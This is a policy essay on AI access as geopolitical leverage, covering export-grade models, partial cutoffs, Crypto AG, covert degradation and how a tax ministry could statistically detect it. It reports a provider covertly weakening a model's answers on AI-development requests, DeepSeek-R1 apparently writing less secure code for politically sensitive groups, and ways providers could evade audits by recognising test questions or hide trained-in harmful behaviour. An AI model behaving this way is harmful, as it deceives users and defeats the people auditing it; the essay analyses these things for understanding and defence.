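Computers of the time were slower than that, but fast enough to break 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the international Netscape browser in eight days, using computers at French research institutions. In early 1997 a student at Berkeley broke another 40-bit cipher in three and a half hours. Foreign customers could see from the key length that they had the weaker product, so this partial cutoff was not secret.

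The government also made exceptions by sector. From 1997, it let international browsers switch to 128-bit keys when they connected to an approved bank, while the same browsers still used 40-bit keys with ordinary shops.

The policy collapsed because others could supply what the United States withheld. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and a good programmer anywhere could turn it into software. The Atlantic Council attributes the end of the controls to open-source alternatives, competitive pressure from Europe and the commercial cost to American firms. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of strong encryption to most customers after a single review. Some of the weak code was still in use in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use old export-grade keys. The vulnerable sites included some run by US agencies.

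A similar policy for AI would probably last longer, because a few good programmers can't write a frontier model from published mathematics. Strong encryption written abroad was as good as the American kind, whereas open-weight models, the nearest equivalent of open-source encryption, are some months behind the best closed models as of late 2026.

### Whether a milder threat wins more

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will offer different countries different versions of the same AI. Access would become "an alliance benefit that can be expanded, conditioned, or withdrawn". This would probably give Washington more leverage than threatening to cut countries off completely.

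A target is more likely to believe a small threat than a large one. Suppose a total cutoff would cost the minister's country 20% of a year's output, but the minister sees only a one in 20 chance that an ally would impose one. The expected loss from refusing the ally's demand is 1% of output. If a restriction to last year's model would cost 3% and the minister sees a one in two chance of it, the expected loss is 1.5%, so the milder threat could win a larger concession.

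After a total cutoff, the supplier has nothing left to take away. If it starts by limiting how much AGI the customer can use, it can still threaten to remove the newest model, and then the one before. It can also reverse each step as a reward, for instance by restoring a tax ministry's AI agents a thousand at a time.

A narrow restriction would also provoke less opposition. The supplier could slow the tax ministry's AI agents and leave the country's hospitals alone, which would avoid harm to patients and the news coverage of it. The provider would keep most of its revenue and complain less to its home government. The company and the government could sustain such a restriction for years, whereas the June 2026 order, which also affected American users, lasted less than three weeks.

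A supplier can give an innocent reason for limiting access. When the White House objected to giving more users access to Mythos, it cited misuse and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied only the shortage. Outsiders had no easy way to check either claim.

But mild pressure gives the target time to find a substitute. During the standoff over Mythos, the French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral began developing a European alternative, according to The Next Web. War on the Rocks warns that every unpredictable pause in American access pushes developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Even Chicago Policy Review argues that Washington should reserve revocation for emergencies, because routine use would teach allies to hedge.

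Countries don't always use the time they have to adapt. Russia had years of warning about SWIFT and still had no adequate replacement when its banks lost access. A restriction can also be too mild to justify the cost of escaping it. If a restriction costs a country 2% of output a year, and building a replacement costs 15% of a year's output, the replacement pays for itself only if the restriction lasts at least seven and a half years. A government that expects the restriction to get worse would start building sooner, so a supplier that tightens it gradually gives the target a stronger reason to build.

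The innocent excuse can also work against the supplier. A minister who believes that the ministry lost its newest model for safety reasons has no reason to drop the tax. The supplier has to tell someone what it wants, even if only in private, and then the excuse deceives only the public. A supplier with honest safety reasons, on the other hand, may be suspected of coercion. ENISA's long wait may have come from American pressure, from the June export order or from an ordinary dispute over terms, which neither side made public. Whatever the cause, Europeans who suspected pressure had the same reason to look for alternatives.

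Whether a supplier treats similar users alike gives some clue to its motives. The limit on GPT-5.6 also applied to Americans and ended after technical tests, which suggests a safety measure. Japan's access to Mythos came through a conversation between finance ministers, which looks more political, although Mythos was dangerous enough for a government to want a say in who had it. If a restriction applied to one country's ministries the week before a trade vote but not to equally risky users elsewhere, few people would believe that its purpose was safety.

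Partial cutoffs seem the better tool for a supplier that wants small concessions from a country it will keep dealing with. They are less useful to a supplier that wants a major concession within days.

### More settings than SWIFT or GPS

Governments could also apply earlier cutoffs in part, but with fewer choices than AGI would give them. The EU could choose which Russian banks to remove from SWIFT, but SWIFT had no degraded version of its messaging service to offer them. Google could withhold its apps from Huawei's new phones while keeping them on old ones, but it couldn't make Huawei's phones worse at some tasks for only one ministry.

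An AI provider handles every request on its own machines and can treat each request differently. It knows which account sent the request and can use a filter to check the subject before the model answers. A provider with four model versions, ten kinds of task it can allow or block, and five speed limits has 4 × 2^10 × 5, or 20,480, possible settings for each customer, and it can change them at any time. Chicago Policy Review contrasts this with a fighter aircraft, which allies may also receive in a weaker version but which changes little after delivery.

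People can get around these controls when the provider doesn't know who its users are. Chinese researchers reach American models through proxies, and a group of unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A tax ministry would find it harder to evade the controls, because it needs a large, steady service and can't easily hide who it is.

The adjustable error in GPS is the closest parallel, because the US government could make the civilian signal better or worse without switching it off. But the government could adjust only the size of the error, and couldn't increase it for one country without also affecting the neighbours. Ground stations could correct the error because their true positions were known. A ministry with a weaker model can't correct the model's mistakes in the same way, because it would need to know the right answers already.

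## Covert degradation

Covert degradation occurs when a provider deliberately makes its service worse and hides this from the user. A tax ministry that is openly limited to last year's model can stop giving that model the hardest cases, but it will keep trusting the newest model with them if the provider has secretly made that model worse. Anyone who alleges covert degradation has to show that the service got worse, that the provider intended this, and that the provider hid it.

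Most bad service fails at least one of these tests. Washington added the error to civilian GPS on purpose, but did so publicly. A provider that announces it will pass some requests to a weaker model is also open about the change. Software faults and unintended biases make a service worse by accident.

Cost-cutting is harder to classify. A provider can quantize a model, which means storing its parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory, without telling customers. The answers may get slightly worse, but a provider that only wants to save money would prefer that they didn't, whereas one trying to harm the ministry would want them to. The ministry gets the same bad answers either way, but the motive matters for judging whether a government is behind the decline.

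### Crypto AG's cipher machines

The best-documented precedent involves Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. DW reports that the agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. The customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald.

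The Crypto AG machines did everything an embassy could easily check. A clerk could encrypt a message, and the foreign ministry at home could decrypt it. The flaw was in how the machines scrambled the message, so codebreakers who knew the design could break it with far less work than the customer believed. In *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, Schneier (2008) quoted an account in which American intelligence rigged the machines differently for different target countries, though he added that outsiders didn't know the truth.

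The operation lasted almost half a century. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Suspicion had begun much earlier. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He had known nothing about the rigging, but after his release he told journalists what he had come to suspect. Several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon went back to buying the machines.

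Proof came only in February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published material from the intelligence services' own histories of the operation. The investigation had taken more than two years, according to Crypto Museum, whose founders advised on it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known about the rigging and that only the details were new. Customers therefore had public grounds for suspicion for more than 25 years before anyone could prove the rigging.

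Crypto AG passes all three tests, but its owners wanted to eavesdrop on their customers. They had no reason to threaten anyone with the flaw in the machines, because a customer who knew about it would have stopped using them.

### Rocket launchers for Ukraine

A supplier can also alter a weapon before handing it over. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed US officials, reported that the United States had modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it was sending to Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of nearly 200 miles, even if Ukraine bought some from another country. The launchers could still fire rockets with a range of about 50 miles. The stated reason for the change was to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia. The United States had supplied 20 of the launchers since June, according to The Hill's *US secretly modified HIMARS for Ukraine*.

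The change deliberately made the launchers less capable than standard ones, but it is much less clear that Washington hid it from Ukraine. The press called it secret because the public hadn't known, but Ukrainian officers may have known. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* points out that Washington had openly refused to supply the missile. Ukraine therefore knew about the limit, even if it didn't know how the Pentagon enforced it. The analyst Gustav Gressel told DW that the United States could reverse the modification. Ukraine was firing ATACMS by October 2023, so by then it had launchers that could use them.

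### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have covertly degraded an AI service. This is only weak evidence that none has, since nobody could prove the Crypto AG operation for almost fifty years. The closest known case involves a company acting on its own.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it had a hidden limit in addition to its announced filters for hacking, biology and chemistry. If a request seemed to be about building frontier AI models, for instance designing their training systems, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic weakened the answer without telling the user. It could do this by rewriting the request, shifting the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of retrained parameters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from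 fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Customers could therefore learn that the limit existed, but not when it applied to them. The policy was meant to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

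Anthropic had a practical reason for secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner. A visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it by rewording requests until one gets through.

Researchers and developers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised the next day. It kept the restriction but made it visible, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would get a notice each time.

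Open diversion can lower quality too. On a test of 89 programming tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 88%. Fable 5's safeguards diverted about a fifth of its attempts to Opus 4.8. But a customer who is notified of a diversion can take the request to another provider.

The first version of the limit on AI development passes all three tests, at least for a user who got a weakened answer without being told. No government is known to have asked for it, but Anthropic had built a way to weaken answers on one subject in a product on general sale, and a provider could aim something similar at one customer's account. Doing this covertly takes some skill. The system card reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user might have noticed.

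### Faults that users took for sabotage

Customers had previously accused Anthropic of secretly weakening its models, apparently wrongly. In August and September 2025, three software bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The first began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

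Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes. The announcement came more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Something similar happened the following spring. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported speculation that the company was saving computing power for its newer models, which it denied. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes:

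- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less. It announced this in the product.
- On 26 March it released a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it told the model to write shorter messages, which hurt the quality of its code.

Weeks of internal testing found nothing wrong with the instruction to be brief, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the memory bug even with the code, the machines and the usage records, whereas a foreign ministry would have had only the model's answers.

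In the same account, Anthropic promised that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than seven weeks later, it launched Fable 5 with the hidden limit. The earlier faults still look like accidents, since Anthropic explained them in detail and gained little from angering its customers. But a provider's assurance doesn't rule out covert degradation, and ordinary bugs would give a hostile provider a believable excuse.

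### Whether the advertised model is answering

Researchers have developed ways to check from outside which model a service is running. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares the wording of answers. An auditor sends about 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each. The auditor then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the auditor concludes that the service is running something different.

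In simulations with known changes, such as quantization, this method typically caught the change about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then used it to audit 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, with each audit costing less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's original models.

A company might have quantized the model to save money, added a hidden watermark to its text or made a mistake in the settings, so these results don't mean that the eleven services were cheating or even that they were worse. In some cases, though, a service's answers differed more from the original model's than an entirely different model's would have.

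Test scores are a weaker check on what a provider is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored almost the same as the originals on standard tests. A dishonest provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise test questions and send those to the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) concludes that scores alone can't expose partial substitution, and proposes a statistical test designed to be harder to evade.

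All these comparisons need a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, this is the published weights, but for a closed model it can only be the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used official services to check unofficial resellers, and found that one reseller's versions of two OpenAI models gave detectably different answers from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. A ministry that buys directly from the provider has no better copy to check against. It can compare new answers with saved ones, but any difference may only mean that the provider updated the model for good reasons.

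### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive groups

Even when the right model is answering, it may serve some users worse than others. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure programs for groups and places that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

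Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the background instructions, which gave details irrelevant to the work, such as who the program was for and where they were based. They sent each combination five times, 30,250 requests in all, and had another AI model grade the security of the code. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in that sample.

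When the instructions included no extra details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs had serious security flaws. When they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is a 43% increase, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer.

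The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs. A simple calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of this size about 3% of the time. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising. Chance alone is a less likely explanation because sensitive names repeatedly coincided with worse code, but the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

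CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to follow official political values. Training the model to follow them may have taught it to associate the groups' names with something bad, and that association may have affected the code it wrote. Lawfare repeats this explanation. If it is right, the code was worse and nobody warned users, but nobody intended the harm.

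The researchers ran the published weights directly, so DeepSeek could not have altered individual answers as the model produced them. The cause had to be in the model itself, so a ministry that ran this model on its own computers would have the same problem.

### How many tasks it takes to notice

Suppose the tax ministry's AI normally handles 90% of cases correctly, and the provider secretly lowers this to 88%. The ministry can test for the change with old cases whose correct answers it knows. But luck also moves the results, so it needs enough cases to tell the two apart. The usual standard is to accept a false alarm in 5% of tests when nothing has changed and to catch a real change 80% of the time. The number of tasks needed before the change, and again after it, is approximately:

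n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. Here the part in square brackets is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.1956. Dividing by 0.02² gives 489, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 3,800 tasks in each sample. That is a manageable number for an office that settles 20,000 cases a day.

A provider could make the change much harder to find by applying it to only one kind of case, such as returns from companies that compete with firms in its home country. If these make up one case in a hundred, a fall in their success rate from 90% to 88% lowers the overall rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

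| What the provider does | New overall success rate | Tasks needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers success from 90% to 88% on all tasks | 88% | 3,800 |
| Lowers success from 90% to 88% on 1% of tasks | 89.98% | 35 million |
| Makes the model fail every time on 1% of tasks | 89.1% | 18,000 |

The office would need seven years to settle 35 million cases. Overall testing would also have been nearly useless against the hidden limit in Fable 5. The limit affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 3,800 requests would have included about one affected request.

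The last row is more encouraging, because severe harm shows up sooner even when it is narrow, and the people who handle those cases would probably notice it before any statistician did. A small decline in a few cases is the hardest to detect, but it also does the least damage unless those cases are very important. For example, a slightly higher chance of a security flaw in the software that pays out refunds could be very expensive.

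### Checks that need fewer tasks

Testing each kind of case separately helps the most. If the ministry suspects a particular 1% of cases, it can test only those, and 3,800 are enough again. An office with 20,000 cases a day would see 200 of these a day and have enough in 19 working days, provided officials worked out the correct answers. But it is hard to know which kind to test, and if the ministry tested 20 kinds every month at the 5% standard, it would get about 12 false alarms a year.

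A fixed set of tests also reduces the number of tasks needed, because the ministry can give the same tasks to the old and new service and ignore those where the result stayed the same. If the new service fails 3% of the tasks that the old one got right and succeeds on another 1% that the old one got wrong, its success rate has again fallen by two points, but about 800 tasks are now enough to detect the drop. The ministry has to keep these tests secret and disguise them as ordinary cases, with new names and dates, so that the provider can't recognise them and answer them with the undamaged model.

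The ministry can use a second model to check cases whose answers nobody knows yet. It can send a sample of the day's returns to both models and have officials examine those on which the models disagree. A sudden rise in disagreements about one kind of return would be a reason to investigate. The second model should come from another country or run on the ministry's own computers, so that the first provider's government can't interfere with it.

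Keeping the weights on the ministry's own computers offers the strongest protection against later tampering, and the ministry can check its files by comparing their digital fingerprint with that of everybody else's copies. To harm one ministry, the developer would have to publish a model that behaved badly only in that ministry's circumstances. Experiments have shown that ordinary tests can miss harmful behaviour that a developer deliberately trained into a model. Holding the weights gives the ministry unlimited time to examine an unchanging copy, but it doesn't make the model trustworthy.

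None of these methods can establish why a service got worse. If a ministry found a real decline, the cause would usually be a bug or cost-cutting. Proving that the provider degraded the service deliberately would probably take documents or an insider willing to talk, as it did with Crypto AG.

### Sabotage and coercion

If the minister doesn't know about a harm, it gives them no reason to drop the tax on technology firms. Hidden harm with no demand attached is sabotage, which may still appeal to a state that wants another state to be weaker. If poorer audit choices cost the ministry 0.5% of its tax revenue each year and nobody noticed for six years, the total loss would be 3% of one year's revenue. A flaw in the other side's network defences might be worth far more before a war.

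The supplier could privately admit the harm to the minister and offer to end it. The minister would then face something like a partial cutoff, but with a weaker reason to give in, because it would be hard to tell whether the supplier had really restored the AI. Iran, by contrast, could see in 2016 that its banks were back on SWIFT. If full quality is worth 3% of output to the country, but the minister sees only a one in three chance that the supplier will keep its word, the promise is worth 1% of output.

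A supplier might also say nothing and let the government suspect that its service is being degraded. That suspicion could make the government more cautious about offending the supplier in general, but it is a clumsy way to win a particular concession, because the government has to guess whether it is being punished and what for.

Suspicion of degradation can be expensive even if nobody has degraded anything. On the day Fable 5 came out, Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that after a bad answer he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had applied. A tax office with the same doubt might have people recheck one case in twenty. If it handles 20,000 cases a day and each official can recheck ten a day, the rechecking would take 100 officials. A rumour of degradation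 would be enough to make the office lose part of what it had saved by using AI.

Suspicion would also hurt the supplier. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden limits in Fable 5 "appalling", and other critics included people who usually support Anthropic, according to Goldman. The company gave up the secrecy within about a day, even though the limits affected only three requests in 10,000. A state customer with few alternatives might stay, as Iran did with Crypto AG, but it could keep its most sensitive work away from the model. And if one government proved that a provider had secretly weakened its service, the provider's other foreign customers would have to wonder whether theirs had been weakened too.

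## When a threat to cut off AI is credible

An open cutoff can also drive away a provider's other customers, so a government that could legally end the tax ministry's access might decide against it. Before Friday, the minister has to judge whether the threat is serious and whether dropping the tax would keep the AI running.

Both judgements fit into one formula:

largest concession worth making = (chance of a cutoff after refusing − chance of a cutoff after conceding) × loss from a cutoff

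In the earlier example, a cutoff would reduce a year's output by a fifth and had a one in four chance of happening if the country refused the demand, so a concession was worth up to 5% of a year's output. That assumed the supplier would keep its word. If a one in ten chance of a cutoff remained after conceding, the concession would be worth only 3%. A supplier can promise access in a treaty or contract, which gives it more to lose by breaking the promise.

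### What the supplier would lose

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $184 million a day worldwide. If foreign customers pay half of that, which is only a guess, cutting them all off would cost the company about $92 million a day, or $34 billion a year. Cutting off one country that pays 1% would cost only about $1.8 million a day. At the rate Anthropic was growing, new sales would have replaced that revenue in about three days.

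The loss is smaller still while computing power is scarce. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term deals that quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If it lost a foreign customer, it could rent less or serve somebody else. But Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. That averages about $45 billion a year, so the company will need many customers to pay for the new data centres once they open.

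The provider's government decides on the cutoff but the provider loses the sales, so officials can threaten one without bearing that loss themselves. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors. Four days after the June order, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to launch its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order.

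Cutting off allies could also set back the US government's own plans. The Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI aims to make American AI the world standard and to have allies build on it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Allies are less likely to do so if they expect to lose access. Washington sometimes acts on this kind of worry. In 2025 it loosened its controls on Nvidia chips for China because it expected Chinese buyers to turn to Huawei instead, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

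### What leaders and rivals did in June 2026

The G7 met in Evian, France, three days after the US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. President Emmanuel Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). His forecast also served to promote France's own AI industry.

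Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was milder. In the text on his official website, PMINDIA, he asks for broad and inclusive access to frontier models so that democratic nations can defend their infrastructure, and he does not mention the United States or the order.

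None of the leaders at the summit abandoned American AI. Macron pleaded with Washington to share its best models, and the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to them. Canada was open to an American-led coalition on AI, but the summit produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

Rival developers used the order to advertise their models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, give three examples. The day after the order, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model. The Japanese company Sakana offered its Fugu Ultra as frontier AI "without the risk of export controls". Training a model takes much longer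 than a day, so the order can have changed little more than the timing and marketing of these releases, although Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. Rio also built its model on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it still relied on foreign technology.

### Whether customers left

Many people were already using Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. They published these figures on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so the order can't explain most of the rise. The two percentages seem to cover different sets of models. They are also shares of tokens, so a cheap model can have a large share of use and a small share of revenue. Low prices were probably the main attraction. The Carnegie Endowment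 (2025) had warned that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese models might become the default in much of the world.

Anthropic's accounts don't show customers leaving in large numbers. Its revenue was 47% higher in the three months after Fable 5 returned than in the three months before. Growth had slowed from 144% the previous quarter, and the increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue in the later quarter by about $600 million, according to Nolan, but without them growth would still have been only about 52%. Few companies can keep doubling their sales every quarter, so a slowdown was likely anyway. Some foreign customers may have left, but sales to others more than made up for them.

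Rijo reports that by the end of September, customers who had been with Anthropic a year earlier were bringing in about nine times as much revenue as they had then. That average could easily have risen this much even if a few foreign ministries had left. It is also no guide to what governments are planning, because large organisations change suppliers slowly. In July, James Lewis wrote for the Washington think tank CEPA that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers and that China was the only other source. Looking for another supplier is easy, and some of these customers may have stayed after seeing the alternatives.

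Experts disagree about what the order revealed. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States would use AI as a weapon against its allies. Reiners, writing for CEPA, argued in October that European fears were overblown. In Reiners's account, Washington reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool it had, and could find ways to coerce its allies that hurt American companies less if it wanted to.

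Reiners is probably right about the motive, since the order came with no known demand on an ally. The point about self-harm is weaker because it applies to a worldwide shutdown, and limiting access for one country's ministries would cost an American company very little.

The United States has also refused to rule out another cutoff. In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for AI. The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, had made guaranteed access to American chips and models his first request, but Reiners reports that he did not get it. Washington may only have wanted to stay free to deal with dangerous models. But that freedom would also let it make threats, and European governments can't tell which it intends.

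### What the target can threaten in return

Some countries make things that American AI companies can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House calls this a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest manufacturer of chips for other companies, including Nvidia. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds South Korean memory chips, and European and Japanese optics, wafers and materials.

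These threats work slowly, because American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. If the Dutch government answered a cutoff by stopping ASML's exports, it would slow the growth of American computing power next year, while the cutoff would disrupt its own offices the same afternoon. The government would do better to make the threat in advance, as a deterrent. But Washington could retaliate, and its export rules already reach some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Brookings therefore advises against using these positions as pressure and hopes that mutual dependence will restrain both sides.

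Countries with land and electricity can offer sites for data centres and could cut the power if the provider cut off the AI. The provider would then lose whatever share of its computing was there. A large market also gives a country leverage, but the tax ministry's country has little because it accounts for only 1% of the provider's revenue. It would need to act with other countries, each of which might be tempted to make its own deal, as Japan did to get Mythos Preview.

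Washington may also discourage such groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that members of Pax Silica can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It isn't clear whether Washington sent it. The letter was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft doesn't name China, so the wording could also cover a group of American allies.

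Finally, a target can threaten to turn to China. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) points out that Chinese models can change the balance if they are useful and easy to get, even if they aren't the best. A country that could move its tax ministry to a Chinese model in a week would have a good answer to the ultimatum. But if that country relies on American troops or intelligence, Washington may doubt that it would risk them over an AI contract. The threat would be especially hard to believe from the EU, which has spent the past few years restricting Chinese technology on security grounds.

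### Forethought's plan for middle powers

An essay by the research group Forethought includes these threats in a plan for middle powers, countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that have influence over AI but don't lead it. According to the essay, American companies are likely to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but the United States needs allies to be sure of beating China.

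In the first stage of the plan, the middle powers use that need to secure access to frontier AI. They offer data-centre sites, invest in AI companies, support American foreign policy and keep supplying chips and chipmaking equipment. If Washington refuses access, they sell the chips and equipment to China instead. Later, they demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal.

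The United States could break any such bargain once it no longer needed foreign chips, and the kill switches address this weakness. But using one would mean attacking a much stronger country, and few American leaders would expect Britain or Japan to do that.

Forethought also advises middle powers to use as much AI as they can, because a provider then loses more by cutting them off, but the user's own loss usually grows faster. If a ministry gets $5 worth of work for every $1 it pays, each extra dollar it spends adds at most $1 to the provider's loss from a cutoff and $4 to its own. Using more AI strengthens the ministry's position only if the ministry keeps a good fallback.

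In the second stage, if the middle powers are falling hopelessly behind, they would insist that the leading country design its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them. Forethought admits that a binding version would be extremely hard to arrange. The United States would have to make itself permanently unable to retrain or replace the system, and other countries would have to verify that it had done so.

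### A joint model for $500 billion

A more direct way to escape dependence would be for countries to build their own frontier model. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that a group of democracies could do this for about $500 billion over four years. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project that started two years late would cost about $900 billion.

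The members he has in mind are the European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Their combined output is more than $30 trillion a year, so the project would cost them about 0.4% of their output each year, or 1.5% of one year's output in total. If losing AGI would cost them a fifth of a year's output, at least a one in 13 chance of preventing that loss would justify the project as insurance alone.

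However, a country building its way out of dependence would depend on the United States most heavily at the start. Leicht estimates that the project would need about three million advanced American chips. Brookings reports that the Japanese industrial consortium Noetra plans a cluster with less than 1% of that number, about 27,500, though its chips would be a newer type. Washington could refuse to export the chips, or retaliate by imposing tariffs or reducing its help for Ukraine. The project's engineers would also want American coding agents, though they have probably become less dependent on them since June, because the best open-weight models now come close to American ones on some coding tests.

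Money is an obstacle even without American pressure. In July 2026 the EU offered up to €10 billion of public funds for large AI data centres, a little over 2% of Leicht's figure. He doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share of a speculative project with no clear way to earn the money back, and thinks the project probably won't happen.

He would rather the middle powers became indispensable suppliers to American AI, for instance by building the factories that turn its discoveries into medicines and machines. But he regards every strategy short of a frontier model as a bet that AI will become a cheap commodity, that fast followers will keep up, or that users will collect most of the gains.

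### Caffarra's objection

Caffarra objected to this kind of partnership in November 2026, arguing that Europe is being talked into conceding almost anything for access, including cheap energy and easier building permits for American cloud companies. Her targets include an essay by Leicht. She expects factories tied to one American model to get little of the gains because they would have no alternative supplier. She adds that Europe made the same mistake when its businesses built on American search engines and app stores and expected fair terms.

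She is right that getting a fair share of the gains depends on having an alternative. But she also points out that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the best American ones, which gives factories an alternative if they prepare to switch. A manufacturer could use an American model without being locked in if it kept its data in its own systems and regularly tested an open model. A manufacturer that does neither will be in the position she describes, whatever its government negotiates.

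What Europe offers in exchange for access to AI also matters. If it provides sites for data centres, it could switch those data centres off in a dispute. Subsidies alone would not give it that option, because the money would already have been spent.

### The argument from a growing lead

All these bargaining positions assume that the supplier still wants something from its customers and allies. An AGI leader might need them less every year. Forethought warns that the longer middle powers wait to demand protection, the less leverage they will have, because the United States will have pulled further ahead. The argument that threats become cheaper for the leader has three premises:

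1. The leader stays ahead, and its lead in useful capability grows.
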